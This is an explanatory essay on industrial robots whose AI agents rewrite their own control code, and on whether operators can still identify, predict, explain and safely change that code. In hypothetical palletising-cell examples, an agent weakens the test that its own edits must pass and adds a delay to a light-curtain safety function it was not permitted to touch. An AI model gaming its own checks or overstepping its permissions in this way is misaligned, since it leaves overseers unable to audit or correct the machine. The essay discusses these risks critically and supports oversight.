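# Industrial Robots That Rewrite Their Own Control Code, and Whether Their Operators Can Still Understand Them

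## How a robot's control software is built and who changes it

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that lifts, welds, paints or packs things in a factory. Engineers write the software that controls its every move, test it, load it onto the machine, and then mostly leave it alone until the product changes or something breaks. AI coding agents, which write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input, can now do much of this work. If a factory also lets an agent put its own changes into use, the result is self-modification, in which the machine, or an AI agent attached to it, rewrites the machine's control code. The people responsible for the machine may then no longer be able to read its program, predict what it will do or work out afterwards why it did it.

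Control code means the programs that decide what a machine's motors, grippers and valves do, as distinct from the data those programs process. Operators, in the broad sense, are everyone on site who must run or repair the machine or who is responsible for it. How much of their understanding they could lose when a robot rewrites its own code depends on how factories already build and change that code.

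### The palletising cell

In an invented but ordinary example, cardboard boxes arrive on a conveyor and halt at an end stop, where a light sensor detects them. A robot arm with a vacuum gripper picks up each box and sets it down on a pallet. A fence surrounds the arm, with one opening where a forklift collects full pallets. The factory has also connected an AI agent that is allowed to edit only the picking routine, the part of the control code that governs how the arm approaches, grips and lifts each box.

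The robot controller is the cabinet supplied with the arm. Its program is largely a list of positions with instructions for moving between them: go to a point ten centimetres above the box, descend slowly, switch on the vacuum, rise. The controller works out a path and drives the motor in each joint so that the arm follows it, correcting the movement many times a second. The robot's maker wrote the path-planning software, and customers can rarely edit it. The picking routine is one level above that software, in the program's list of positions and instructions.

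The robot controller gets all its information about the conveyor and the pallet from the programmable logic controller, or PLC, an industrial computer that reads sensors, runs its program and sets outputs in a fixed, repeating cycle. The PLC coordinates this cell. It runs the conveyor, checks that a pallet is in place, signals the robot to start a pick, and restarts the conveyor when the robot signals that the box is clear.

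Because the controllers exchange signals, an edit to one can change what another does. Suppose that, to save time, the agent moves the "box clear" signal in the picking routine a fifth of a second earlier. The PLC now starts the conveyor while the box still hangs over the end stop, and the next box may hit it. An engineer who read only the PLC code would find no change.

A separate safety controller monitors the emergency-stop buttons and a light curtain across the opening in the fence. It runs the cell's safety functions, those whose failure would raise the risk of injury. If someone walks through the light curtain, the controller stops the arm, whatever the other programs command. In many newer plants, the safety program and the ordinary program share a physical PLC, and the vendor's software keeps them separate.

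Engineers write all of this on a computer, usually a laptop, using the controller vendor's programming software, such as TIA Portal for Siemens controllers or Studio 5000 Logix Designer for Rockwell Automation ones. The controller runs a compiled version of the program, which does not always match the version on the computer.

### One pass through a PLC program

Two lines are enough to show how a PLC works. They are in Structured Text, a common PLC language, where `:=` means "set to".

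```
RunConveyor := AutoMode AND NOT BoxAtStop;
StartPick   := BoxAtStop AND PalletInPlace AND RobotReady;
```

The conveyor runs if the cell is in automatic mode and no box is at the stop. The robot gets its start signal if a box is at the stop, a pallet is in place and the robot has reported that it is ready.

The PLC runs its program in a continuous loop, whether or not a box has arrived. According to Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2014), a manual for its S7-1500 controllers, the processor copies the state of the inputs into memory, runs the program on that copy, writes the results to the outputs and starts again. These steps always happen in the same order, but the length of a cycle varies. By default, a cycle lasts at least 1 millisecond and may last up to 150 milliseconds. In the manual's example, it ranges from 7 to 12 milliseconds.

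Suppose each PLC cycle takes 10 milliseconds. If a box reaches the stop just after the PLC has copied its inputs, the program runs that cycle as if the stop were empty. It detects the box in the next cycle and switches off the conveyor at the end of it, nearly 20 milliseconds after the box arrived. A belt running at half a metre a second moves about a centimetre in that time.

Because the loop updates the outputs only once per cycle, the last line to set an output determines its value. If somebody adds `RunConveyor := AutoMode AND NOT PalletFull;` two hundred lines below the original conveyor line, the original line stops having any effect and the belt goes on pushing boxes against the end stop, even though both lines look sensible on their own.

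New code can also stop a line by running too slowly. If a cycle exceeds the time limit, the processor runs an error routine, or halts if the engineer has not supplied one. Engineers can let urgent events interrupt the loop, but Siemens advises doing this only for a few selected events, because heavy use of interrupts makes the program's timing less predictable. The basic order of steps in the cycle has also changed over the years. In Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2018), the processor writes its outputs at the start of the following cycle, just before it reads the inputs.

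### An ordinary change

Suppose the packaging supplier switches to a lighter cardboard and the arm begins to drop boxes. A shift supervisor reports the problem, and a controls engineer, the person who writes and maintains the cell's programs, takes it on.

*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes the usual routine: read the list of inputs and outputs, open the vendor's software, look up the documentation, write code, compile it, fix the errors, and repeat. In the palletising cell, the engineer slows the lift and makes the arm wait for a firmer vacuum. The engineer also has to edit the PLC program, because some picks will now take longer than four seconds, which triggers an alarm.

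At plants that use simulation, the next step is to run the new program on a software copy of the controller, against a model of the cell. Controls, Drives & Automation's *AI orchestrated system design*, a trade article about a Rockwell demonstration, describes the traditional set-up as fragmented, with separate tools for simulation, programming, configuration and testing. Engineers have to translate the simulated model by hand into code that a controller can run. A simulation of this cell would catch the four-second alarm, but it would probably not show how the new cardboard flexes under a suction cup.

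The engineer then loads the program in one of two ways. *Updating the PLC project on the PLC*, a help page from the German controller maker Beckhoff, recommends a full download, which stops the running program and restarts it, putting the outputs into a defined state. An online change replaces only the modified parts while the machine keeps running, which avoids the cost of stopping the line. Beckhoff advises it only for minor edits and warns that nobody can reliably predict how the program will behave after more extensive ones.

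A machine keeps its state through an online change. Beckhoff's *Performing an Online Change* gives the example of homing, the start-up step in which a machine drives an axis to a reference position to set the zero point for later measurements. Homing and similar steps do not run after an online change, and the new code carries on from where the old code left off. Someone reading the new program from the top would therefore be reading instructions that the machine never carried out. CODESYS's *Command*, a help page for a programming system that many controller makers build on, also warns of possible injury or death and lists many edits that rule out an online change and force a full download.

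Rockwell's controllers let an engineer try out an edit before making it permanent. According to Rockwell Automation's *Edit a Safety Application*, an edit is "pending" while it exists only in the programming software. Once the engineer accepts it, it becomes a "test" edit, and the controller runs the new logic while keeping the old logic in memory, unused. The engineer can then cancel the edit or finalise it, and Rockwell Automation's *Finalize all edits in a program* warns that finalising cannot be undone.

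The last step is commissioning. The engineer runs the cell at reduced speed with a hand near the stop button, then at full speed, watches a pallet or two fill up, and writes down what changed.

How strictly an edit is checked depends on whether it changes safety logic or standard code. For safety logic, Rockwell Automation requires authorised and specially trained staff, a documented impact analysis and fresh validation of everything affected before the machine resumes work. ABB's safety PLC leaves safe operation as soon as anyone starts an online change. If online edits change only standard routines, Rockwell does not require validation before the machine returns to normal operation, but the engineer must make sure that altered timing does not disrupt the safety program. Rockwell's *Online Edits*, guidance for redundant controllers, does advise engineers to validate and document all test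 edits first. A picking routine would normally count as standard code, so how strictly changes to it are checked depends a good deal on the plant's own practices.

A technician may fix a fault at night from one laptop and leave the official project on another unchanged. Beckhoff offers a tool that compares the project on the engineering computer with the one on the controller, but the detailed comparison works only if someone has set the project to store its source code on the controller. Otherwise the tool gives a rough overview of which blocks differ.

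### Who needs to understand what

The line operator, who brings pallets and clears jams, does not need to understand the code. The operator only needs the machine to behave the same way from day to day and the message on the screen to match the fault.

A maintenance technician also needs to know, usually in a hurry, which signal the program is waiting for and whether the copy on the laptop matches the one in the machine. Spare parts can make the two differ. iProUP, an Argentine business news site, quotes Olaf Clemens, the head of the packaging-machine maker SN Maschinenbau, on technicians who replace a failed controller with one that has sat in a storeroom for years with outdated software on it. Clemens was concerned about security, but if the spare also holds an old control program, installing it brings back a routine that everyone else thinks has been removed.

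The controls engineer has to know the whole program well enough to change one part without breaking another, and learning it takes time even when the program isn't changing. Siemens reports that new engineers at a large builder of automotive production lines spent weeks learning a project's structure before they could contribute. Some of the necessary knowledge is not in the program. Kersting and Benndorf found this when they connected an AI model to a small sorting machine. Besides giving the model the signal lists and existing code, they had to explain where the magazines of parts stood and which way the belt ran.

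An outside integrator, the firm that designed and installed the cell, may come back after two years to add a second conveyor. Its engineers remember the program they delivered and need to find out how the present one differs and why. An accident investigator needs to know which version was running at the time of the accident, who or what had changed it, and who approved the change. Even a clear program on the controller is little help to the investigator if it was loaded after the accident.

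The same edit can therefore be trivial to one of these people and serious for another. If the agent cuts half a second from each pick without recording the change, the line operator sees a slightly faster arm, but the investigator may have no evidence to examine.

### AI agents in control engineering in late 2026

Siemens already sells a coding agent for this kind of work, the Eigen Engineering Agent, which connects to TIA Portal and works on the customer's actual project. According to Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*, the agent writes PLC code both as text and in ladder logic (a graphical language that resembles a wiring diagram), adapts existing code, creates test routines and fixes compile errors. It checks its output against the project's requirements and revises it until it is what Siemens calls "ready for review", and an engineer then reviews it.

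Siemens claims that the agent completes work two to five times faster than manual methods, with up to 80 per cent higher "solution quality", and that over 100 companies in 19 countries have piloted it. Siemens does not explain in its launch announcement how it measured quality. According to Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, a practitioner's blog post, Siemens says that it cannot guarantee that the generated PLC code is fully correct and that engineers must check it.

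The agent also explains programs. An engineer can ask it to show every block that controls a given station, and Siemens says this cut the learning period at the automotive line builder from weeks to days. This is again a vendor's anecdote, but if the result holds more widely, it would be evidence that using more AI in control engineering need not reduce human understanding.

Rockwell Automation (2026) announced its counterpart, FactoryTalk Conductor, on 21 October and expects to release it commercially in the first quarter of 2027. An engineer types a request in ordinary language, and the software coordinates several agents across the programming tool, an emulated controller, a 3D simulation and the design tool for operator screens. Customers can add their own agents. A day later, Rockwell Automation (2026) said it wants agents to take on increasingly complex work while engineers "remain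 responsible for oversight, validation and critical decisions". iProUP reported the same division of work from Rockwell's trade fair in November, where exhibitors described agents that propose changes and engineers who test them in simulation before authorising them.

On 3 December Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a demonstration of an agent that writes PLC code on a computer at the plant, without a cloud connection. The agent runs in a sandbox that blocks access to any file or network address not on an approved list and can log attempts to reach others. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026) noted that the companies gave no results for code quality or safety validation, and that nothing in the demonstration indicated that code was loaded automatically onto a live controller.

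Engineers can put very different amounts of effort into reviewing control code. The prototype that Kersting and Benndorf built at the Fraunhofer research organisation has four levels of access (advice, code, compilation and deployment), and the engineer must explicitly confirm deployment. That confirmation could follow careful study or be a single click. In their sample session, the engineer deploys the code straight after it compiles. Successful compilation shows only that the code is well formed, and Kersting and Benndorf acknowledge that judging whether it does the right thing would take hardware tests or an expert's reading.

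Siemens's and Rockwell's announcements, and the trade coverage of them, describe no production line where a controller rewrites its own program without review. There is also none among the earlier systems that Kersting and Benndorf compare with their own. One may still exist, since a manufacturer would have little reason to advertise it. The closest research system in that comparison is Spec2Control. It turns written requirements into control diagrams and loads them onto a controller, and it requires an engineer's input only at steps where its confidence is low. Its published results come from 65 test cases.

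Siemens has a commercial product that comes close to rewriting its own control code. Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* describes a loop in which a factory retrains AI models on its production data, validates them and redeploys them on site. PLCs can then use the models' output for tasks such as motion control, so the machine's movements may change with every new model even though the engineer's PLC program stays the same.

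## What counts as a machine rewriting its own control code

Self-modification requires the machine or its AI agent both to write the new control code and to put it into use. This excludes changes in behaviour that leave the program untouched, as well as program changes in which the machine had no part. European machinery law uses a different term, "self-evolving behaviour", which has different boundaries. Whether a particular change qualifies as self-modification depends on what it alters, who or what decides to make it, and whether it lasts.

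### What changes, who decides and whether it lasts

An agent with access to a robot's software could alter a speed setting, a routine, or the test a new routine must pass before the robot uses it. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, distinguishes the software a robot uses to carry out its tasks from its improvement procedure, meaning whatever produces or judges changes to that software. The distinction is useful because a change to the improvement procedure may not visibly affect the robot for some time.

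Siemens' agent writes PLC code, but an engineer reviews it and decides whether to put it on a machine, so this is not self-modification. Zhou and colleagues are about as strict. They put a robot on the lowest of their six levels, together with robots that keep no changes at all, if its lasting changes depend on people stepping in or labelling results. They do count an outside program, such as a coding agent on a separate server, as part of the robot if the improvement procedure calls it and it writes to the software the robot keeps. By that reasoning, the palletising cell and its agent are one machine.

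Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, are less strict about human involvement. They allow people to correct or approve changes, because they are studying whether experience changes the robot, regardless of who signs off. That makes sense for a study of learning, but approval matters more to the people responsible for a machine, because it means somebody has at least been shown the change. Approval can be a single click, so borderline cases depend on what people in the plant actually do.

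In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), Zhou and colleagues say that a robot has "inherited" a change if the change outlives the episode that produced it and later versions start from it. They call a change that disappears at a declared reset only "task-local adaptation".

Whether a change to an industrial controller lasts can depend on whether someone ticks a box. According to Schneider Electric's help page *Online Change*, an online change modifies the running program but does not affect a restart. In *Codesys Download/Online Edit Boot Application*, a post on the forum of the controller maker Opto 22, a user advises others to tick the option that also updates the start-up copy of the program. Otherwise, a power cut returns the controller to the last fully downloaded version. If the palletising robot's controller treated edits this way, a power cut could erase a month of the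 agent's work, and the arm would start dropping the lighter boxes again.

A change counts under this definition whether or not it is an improvement, because operators need to know about changes that make the machine worse at least as much as those that help. Zhou and colleagues credit a system with self-improvement only if an evaluator outside the robot measures an improvement.

### Degrees of change

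In simplified form, the palletising cell's picking routine might look like this:

```
MoveTo(AboveBox);
MoveTo(BoxTop, SlowSpeed);
VacuumOn();
WaitUntil(Vacuum > FirmGrip);
MoveTo(AboveBox, LiftSpeed);
```

The possible changes range from a single number in this routine to the functions that protect people. They are ordered by what they alter, and later ones are not always more dangerous. A wrong lift speed can make the robot throw a box on the next pick, while a rewritten test may do no harm for months.

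**Retuned parameters.** Controllers have long adjusted their own settings. Schneider Electric's *Auto-Tuning (Heating)* describes a ready-made PLC block that heats a process towards a target temperature and calculates how strongly the temperature controller should react to the present error and to error that has built up over time. The block writes these two settings into a parameter table without changing its own code. *Adaptation and Abstract Runtime Models* (2018) calls this parameter adaptation, as opposed to structural adaptation, which adds, removes or replaces parts of a program.

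In the palletising cell, the agent might lower `LiftSpeed` from 0.5 to 0.4 metres a second. The five lines of code would stay the same, so a reader would have to look up the current value on the running controller. Because the value is data, retuning falls just short of self-modification. The distinction is less clear in practice, since robot programs often store positions and speeds in the same file as the instructions, and changing a number there edits the program.

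**Retrained neural-network weights.** Suppose the cell has a camera and a neural network that chooses where to grip each box. The routine gains one line, `BoxTop := GripModel(CameraImage);`. The network's choice depends on the image and on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the agent retrains the network on last week's dropped boxes, the arm may grip in different places, but the line stays the same. Someone reading the code would see a call to a model, whose weights are stored in a file of perhaps millions of numbers.

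Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques*, divide their field along this line, into systems that store their skills in network weights and systems that write them as code. They say that nobody can edit, audit or recombine what a network has learned once its training is over, which goes too far on auditing. A plant can record which weights file ran on which day and test that file on a thousand boxes, but an engineer cannot learn from reading the file why the arm reached for the corner of a box. Since the weights determine the movement much as a program would, a machine that retrains them and installs the new ones without anyone's approval is modifying itself for practical purposes.

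A language model can write **a new program for one task**. The program is short and calls functions that engineers have supplied, such as "find the box" or "move to this point". If an order arrives for one pallet of odd-sized crates, the model could write a program for that pallet, run it and delete it. People can read the program while the job runs and get a good idea of what the arm will do, but they can't read it afterwards unless someone saved a copy.

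Most research systems of this kind have no lasting memory. Of the 30 code-writing systems that Jena and colleagues rank by how far they improve themselves, 22 carry nothing over from one task to the next, and 13 never revise a program based on how it ran. A deleted program leaves the machine as it was, so strictly it doesn't meet the requirement that a change last. It would still be about the worst case for an accident investigator, because the code that ran would be gone.

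**An edited skill library.** A skill is a reusable routine in a robot's code library, such as "grasp a box". Jena and colleagues find that researchers and companies use the word in at least five senses, including a behaviour encoded in a neural network and a packaged movement sold in an online store. Skills written as code are the only kind that people can inspect, adapt and also combine.

In the palletising cell, the five lines could become a skill called `PickBox`, which the routine for clearing jams also uses. When the agent edits `PickBox` to suit the thin cardboard, jam clearing changes too, even though its own code stays the same. The code would still be ordinary and legible, but a reader would have to follow every call to the current version of the skill. This is the clearest case of self-modification, because the agent changes the program text and puts the change into use, and every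 later job starts from it.

Some research systems also reorganise the library. Lifelong Robot Library Learning, which Zhou and colleagues describe, groups programs with a similar structure, extracts the shared part as a skill and rewrites the existing examples to use it. It did this in simulation, with human demonstrations and hints. The reorganised library may well be tidier, but an engineer who knew the old layout would have to learn the new one.

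**Edited tests or learning procedure.** Suppose the agent tries each new version of `PickBox` in 200 simulated picks and keeps it only if no box falls. The agent then cuts the test to 50 picks, or starts counting a box as held even if the arm drops and recovers it. Someone reading `PickBox` would see nothing unusual. The edit affects the robot later, when the agent installs a version that the old test would have rejected.

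Zhou and colleagues express the general case in one line:

(Θₖ₊₁, Hₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ; Dₖ₊₁)

Here Θ stands for the weights, H for the rest of the software the robot uses in its tasks, Φ for the improvement procedure, D for the accumulated record of experience and k for the round. Φₖ is one of its own inputs, so it can produce a different procedure for the next round. Φ includes the test used to decide which changes to keep, and if that test is rewritten, its own results can't show whether it is still reliable. Zhou and colleagues therefore add an independent evaluator that the procedure cannot read, train on or modify.

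Luo and colleagues use the example of a robot that keeps missing the same grasp to show where ordinary learning ends. Adding a corrected grasp to its training data is a repair, but changing the rule that selects which failed grasps need correction alters the learning procedure itself. In ENPIRE, coding agents already revise the training software based on experiments on robots. Neither survey found a demonstration that a physical robot had become better at improving itself, which is much harder to show than a robot editing its own tests.

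**Editing a safety function** in the palletising cell would mean changing the program that stops the arm when someone breaks the light curtain. The agent might add a half-second delay because the forklift keeps causing stops that look unnecessary. The picking routine would not change. A reader of the safety program would find a timer, perhaps with a sensible-sounding comment beside it. The cell's agent has no permission to make this change. Zhou and colleagues likewise prevent the improvement procedure from changing safety rules, because a procedure that can revise its own acceptance tests might relax the safety requirements among them.

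### Older kinds of changing software

Programmers have long used "self-modifying code" to mean something much smaller, a program that overwrites its own instructions in memory while it runs. On early computers this saved time and scarce memory. A program might begin with an instruction that does nothing, run its set-up steps, and then replace that instruction with a jump past them, so that set-up happens once. Linux still patches itself in memory at start-up to suit the processor it is running on. The programmer has usually worked out the alternatives in advance, and a patient reader can find them in the source. An agent's edit to the picking routine does not appear in any earlier source, although the finished code may look conventional.

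Self-adaptive software comes closer to rewriting its own control code. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) proposed computer systems that would manage themselves according to goals set by administrators. A manager program monitors the system, analyses what it finds, plans a change and executes it, drawing on a shared store of knowledge. Researchers call this loop MAPE-K. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual structure as a managed system that does the work and a managing system that adjusts it.

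In the palletising cell, a managing program could count dropped boxes and switch from a fast picking routine to a gentle one after three drops in an hour. An engineer would have written both routines and the switching rule, and a reader could find them all in the code. In an example from Kephart and Chess, an accounting system decides which version of its software to run, but a person still writes the code. The system installs an upgrade of five modules, and within minutes automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. It returns to the old version, works out which module caused the fault, and sends a report to a human developer, who fixes it.

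That division of labour is weakening. *Adaptability Checking in Multi-Level Complex Systems* (2014) already had a category for "open-adaptive" systems, which accept new kinds of adaptation while they run. Li and colleagues describe language models that summarise successful experiences and reuse them as skills. If those skills are code, the managing system has begun to write the managed one. Kephart and Chess themselves expected that the distinction between manager and managed element might eventually "melt away". The label "self-adaptive" is also loose. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Ali, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) reports no standard understanding of what it means for a system to adopt the MAPE-K design, so the label gives a buyer little idea of who writes a robot's code.

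An engineer's update and an agent's edit can put exactly the same lines of code on a controller. Beckhoff's software, for example, lists a difference as "Declaration of MAIN changed" regardless of who wrote the new declaration. Distinguishing an engineer's update from self-modification therefore requires a separate record of who decided to make the change.

### Two systems from October 2026

Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, put language-model agents in charge of a simulated factory. Six modules surround a hexagonal conveyor and assemble wooden blocks on plates. Each module offers a few fixed skills, such as inserting a block or inspecting a plate, and the agents fill an order by calling these skills in sequence. They compared three arrangements: a single agent controlling everything, a central agent directing specialists,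 and a group of agents passing messages to each other. They ran nine tasks ten times with each arrangement. The central-agent arrangement completed 87 per cent of its runs, and the other two completed 93 per cent each.

The agents' behaviour varied a lot. The simplest order, five identical blocks, needs at least 18 calls. The single agent always filled it, using 18 to 24. In a harder task, one assembly module reported success without placing any blocks, and the agents had to work out that it was broken and use another. When the central-agent version managed this, it needed 44 to 230 calls. Some of the variation was deliberate, because the researchers chose a model setting that lets the agents try different ways to recover.

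None of this is self-modification, because the skills stay as engineers wrote them and the agents change only the order in which they call them. Yet an engineer who had read every skill and the agents' written instructions could not say which sequence would come next, so a machine can become hard to predict without any change to its code. Köhle and colleagues suggest an alternative in which the agents work out a production program in simulation and an engineer approves it before it reaches real hardware. The AI would then write more code, but the engineer would have a fixed program to read.

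*From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent that manages a control program throughout the program's life. The agent would interpret the requirements, write the program, test it against a simulated plant, deploy it, monitor it and write a new version when the requirements change. It would also refine its own skills and develop new ones. These skills include testing in simulation, so the agent could end up changing how it checks its own programs.

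Their demonstration was far smaller. Three coloured LEDs stood in for the conveyor, sensor and robot arm. They were connected to a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer that ran the generated program. The agent, which used the language model DeepSeek V4, ran on a mini PC. The first prompt described a line that sorts one type of product and even gave the pin numbers for the LEDs. The second asked for several product types, each represented by an LED colour that a camera and vision model would recognise. The agent rewrote the program, deployed it and started it without further human help. Liu and colleagues report success at every step, but no timings, repeated runs or faults, and they did not test whether the agent could extend its own skills.

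The demonstration still meets the definition. The agent changed the control program and put the new version into use in place of the old one, without anyone approving the code. It is a modest case because a person asked for the change and the agent only chose how to make it. Zhou and colleagues would probably not call it self-improvement, since the change came from a prompt, not from the machine's own experience.

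Liu and colleagues stress that the generated program is itself deterministic. The AI writes the logic that drives the motors rather than controlling them from moment to moment, and the same inputs to that logic produce the same outputs. This is an advantage over agents that choose each action as they go, because an engineer can read the sorting program and work out how it will handle the next product. The advantage is smaller in the second program, which relies on a vision model to identify the product. It also applies to only one version at a time, because an engineer who understands the current program cannot tell from it what the agent will write next. Liu and colleagues list the correctness and timing of generated programs among the problems still to solve.

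## What it means to understand a control program

People can understand a robot cell in different ways, so the complaint that "nobody understands this code" is too vague to test unless the speaker names something that a particular person can no longer do. An engineer who has read every line of the palletising cell's picking routine may still be unable to say why the arm dropped a box. A line operator may know to the second when the next pick will start without ever having seen the code.

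Four abilities cover most of what people in a plant need from a control program:

- Identify the version that is running. The test is to match the code on the controller to a stored copy.
- Predict what the machine will do in a stated situation. The test is to write down the answer before the machine runs.
- Explain a past event. An explanation should name something that would have prevented the event had it been different, and a replay should confirm it.
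- Change one behaviour without disturbing others. The test is to make the change and then check everything else the machine does.

All four come in degrees.

### Losing one ability at a time

Suppose the agent has saved two versions of the picking routine, and after a power cut nobody knows which one the robot controller has loaded. The versions differ only in how they lift boxes heavier than 12 kilograms, and this week's boxes all weigh less than 9 kilograms. The engineer can still predict every pick, explain a dropped box and adjust the grip in both copies. But when a 15-kilogram box later arrives, the engineer can't predict how the robot will lift it or explain why it fell if it does. People can do without identifying the loaded version only as long as all the possible versions would handle the situation in the same way, which makes identification the most urgent of the four to protect.

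Even when code is short and clear, an engineer may not be able to predict exactly what it will do. The agent might write a routine that tries a random spot on the box, checks the vacuum, and tries another spot if air leaks in, up to five attempts in all. If the routine logs each attempt, the engineer can explain any pick afterwards, for example that the first two spots were on a seam in the tape. The engineer can also change the limit from five attempts to three without affecting anything else. But nobody can predict where the arm will grip the next box. The engineer can still predict that the arm will make no more than five attempts, which may be enough for planning the line's speed.

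To explain an event, people need both the code and a record of what the sensors measured. If a box falls and nobody logged the vacuum reading, a leaking suction cup and a damp carton are equally good explanations. An engineer who knows which version ran, can predict what it does with a good or bad vacuum, and can edit it safely still can't tell which explanation is right without that reading.

The ability to change one thing safely is the hardest to keep, because it requires predicting what the program will do in every situation rather than just one. Over a year, the agent might add forty special cases to the routine, for wet cartons, torn tape, half-empty boxes and so on, many of which use the same `LiftSpeed` setting. The engineer can simulate any box to see what the arm will do, and can check the log to see which cases applied to any past pick. But lowering `LiftSpeed` for a new cardboard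 also changes when the robot signals "box clear" and how long it waits before reporting a jam. If the forty conditions can occur in any combination, the engineer has about a trillion combinations to check.

### Legible, auditable, correct, predictable

These abilities depend on properties of the program and its records that are easy to confuse. Legibility is how well a competent engineer can tell from the code and records, in the time available, what the machine will do and why. Auditability is how well an outsider can establish afterwards which code ran, who or what changed it, and why. A program is correct if it does what its specification requires, whether or not anyone can read it. A machine is predictable if someone can say in advance what it will do, by any means, including running a copy of the program first.

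The two conflicting conveyor lines in the PLC example are legible, but together they push boxes into the end stop. An arm that drops every thirteenth box behaves predictably but incorrectly. A tidy five-line routine that appears on the controller overnight with no record of its origin is legible but not auditable. The neural network that chooses grip points is not legible, but it is auditable if the plant keeps records of its weights files, tests and approvals.

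The people around the cell rely on different properties and have very different amounts of time.

| Role | What they must be able to do | Typical time available | What they rely on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line operator | Predict the normal cycle | Seconds | Predictability |
| Maintenance technician | Identify the version and explain the present stop | Minutes | Legibility of one part |
| Controls engineer | Change one behaviour safely | Hours or days | Legibility of the whole |
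| Outside integrator | Identify what differs from the delivered program, then change it | Days or weeks | Auditability, then legibility |
| Accident investigator | Identify the version that ran and explain one event | Months | Auditability |

The same routine can therefore be clear to the engineer planning next month's changeover but not to the technician standing beside a stopped line. Everyone listed in the table also wants the program to be correct. Correctness can even substitute for understanding for the line operator, who has few questions about a cell that never jams, but not for the investigator, who comes only when something has gone wrong.

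### Thompson's circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to produce an electronic circuit that worked, although he could not say how. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip on which memory bits determine what each small cell does and which of its neighbours it connects to. Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of the chip, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, so it had to time the waves using cells that each pass a signal in a few nanoseconds, while the waves last roughly a hundred thousand times longer.

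A computer started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored how much the average output differed between them. The best string went unchanged into the next generation, and the computer bred the other 49 from parents that tended to score well, with two or three random changes in each. After about 4,100 generations the output was clean. The full run of about 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

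Thompson then looked for cells that he could fix at a constant value without affecting the output. Only 32 of the hundred mattered. Some of those had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range that had occurred during the run, but made brief errors when he warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the same bits into a different part of the same chip, the score fell by about 7 per cent.

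Thompson could identify the design down to the last bit. He could also predict much of its behavior from measurements. The output stayed at 5 volts when the input frequency was above 4.5 kilohertz, stayed at 0 volts when it was below 1.6 kilohertz, and flickered in between. But he could not explain how the circuit distinguished the tones. He let evolution run for another hundred generations to get the circuit working perfectly in its new position.

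He and a colleague later explained part of the circuit. They monitored its power consumption, brought internal signals out to the chip's pins, simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate components. They also examined the first of its ancestors to respond to frequency at all. They divided the circuit into three parts. When the input goes high, the feedback loops in two of them freeze within 20 nanoseconds, and the third holds the output steady. Within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling again, the output is correct for the length of the pulse that has just ended, but they could detect no activity in the circuit during the pulse.

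They worked out how two of the parts turn a brief oscillation in the third into a steady output. They also found that the unconnected cells mattered because they lie on or beside connections whose delays are critical. They never established how the oscillating part retains a trace of the pulse's length. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit reproduced the effect, and their best guess was that charge slowly builds up somewhere in the chip. A buyer would want to know whether the circuit might run well for months and then suddenly misbehave. Their partial explanation was enough to predict that this is very unlikely, because every wave resets the circuit to the same fixed state.

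Most control code is far easier to understand than Thompson's evolved circuit. Thompson points out that human designers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise they could not design it at all. His evolutionary process had no such restriction, but an agent that writes Structured Text does, since each statement has a defined meaning that stays the same from one controller to the next. The network that chooses grips in the palletising cell is more like the circuit, because people can inspect every number in it but can't tell from any of them why it chose a particular grip. Ordinary code could also have a problem like the circuit's sensitivity to temperature. If an agent keeps whichever picking routine does best on one arm, that routine may depend on the arm's worn suction cups and may fail on another cell of the same design.

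### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A much larger case of correct but illegible code came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step.

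The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem exactly matched the library's statement of the hypothesis, and other programs checked the proof itself. People therefore had to make sure that the short statement expressed the hypothesis correctly, but could leave the proof's 17 million lines to the checkers.

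The proof was identified just as completely. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a separate build on an isolated machine exactly reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof. The article also quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thought the proof was very likely correct but said that no human understood it yet. The files gave little help to anyone who tried to understand it, since only one of roughly 175,000 contained comments, according to *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

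Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by deleting whatever the final theorems did not use. According to IT之家, this would have removed only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. Rewriting the proof worked far better. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a compact version of about 76,000 lines. Sernau described expanding the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplifying across the old file boundaries, and packing the result up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

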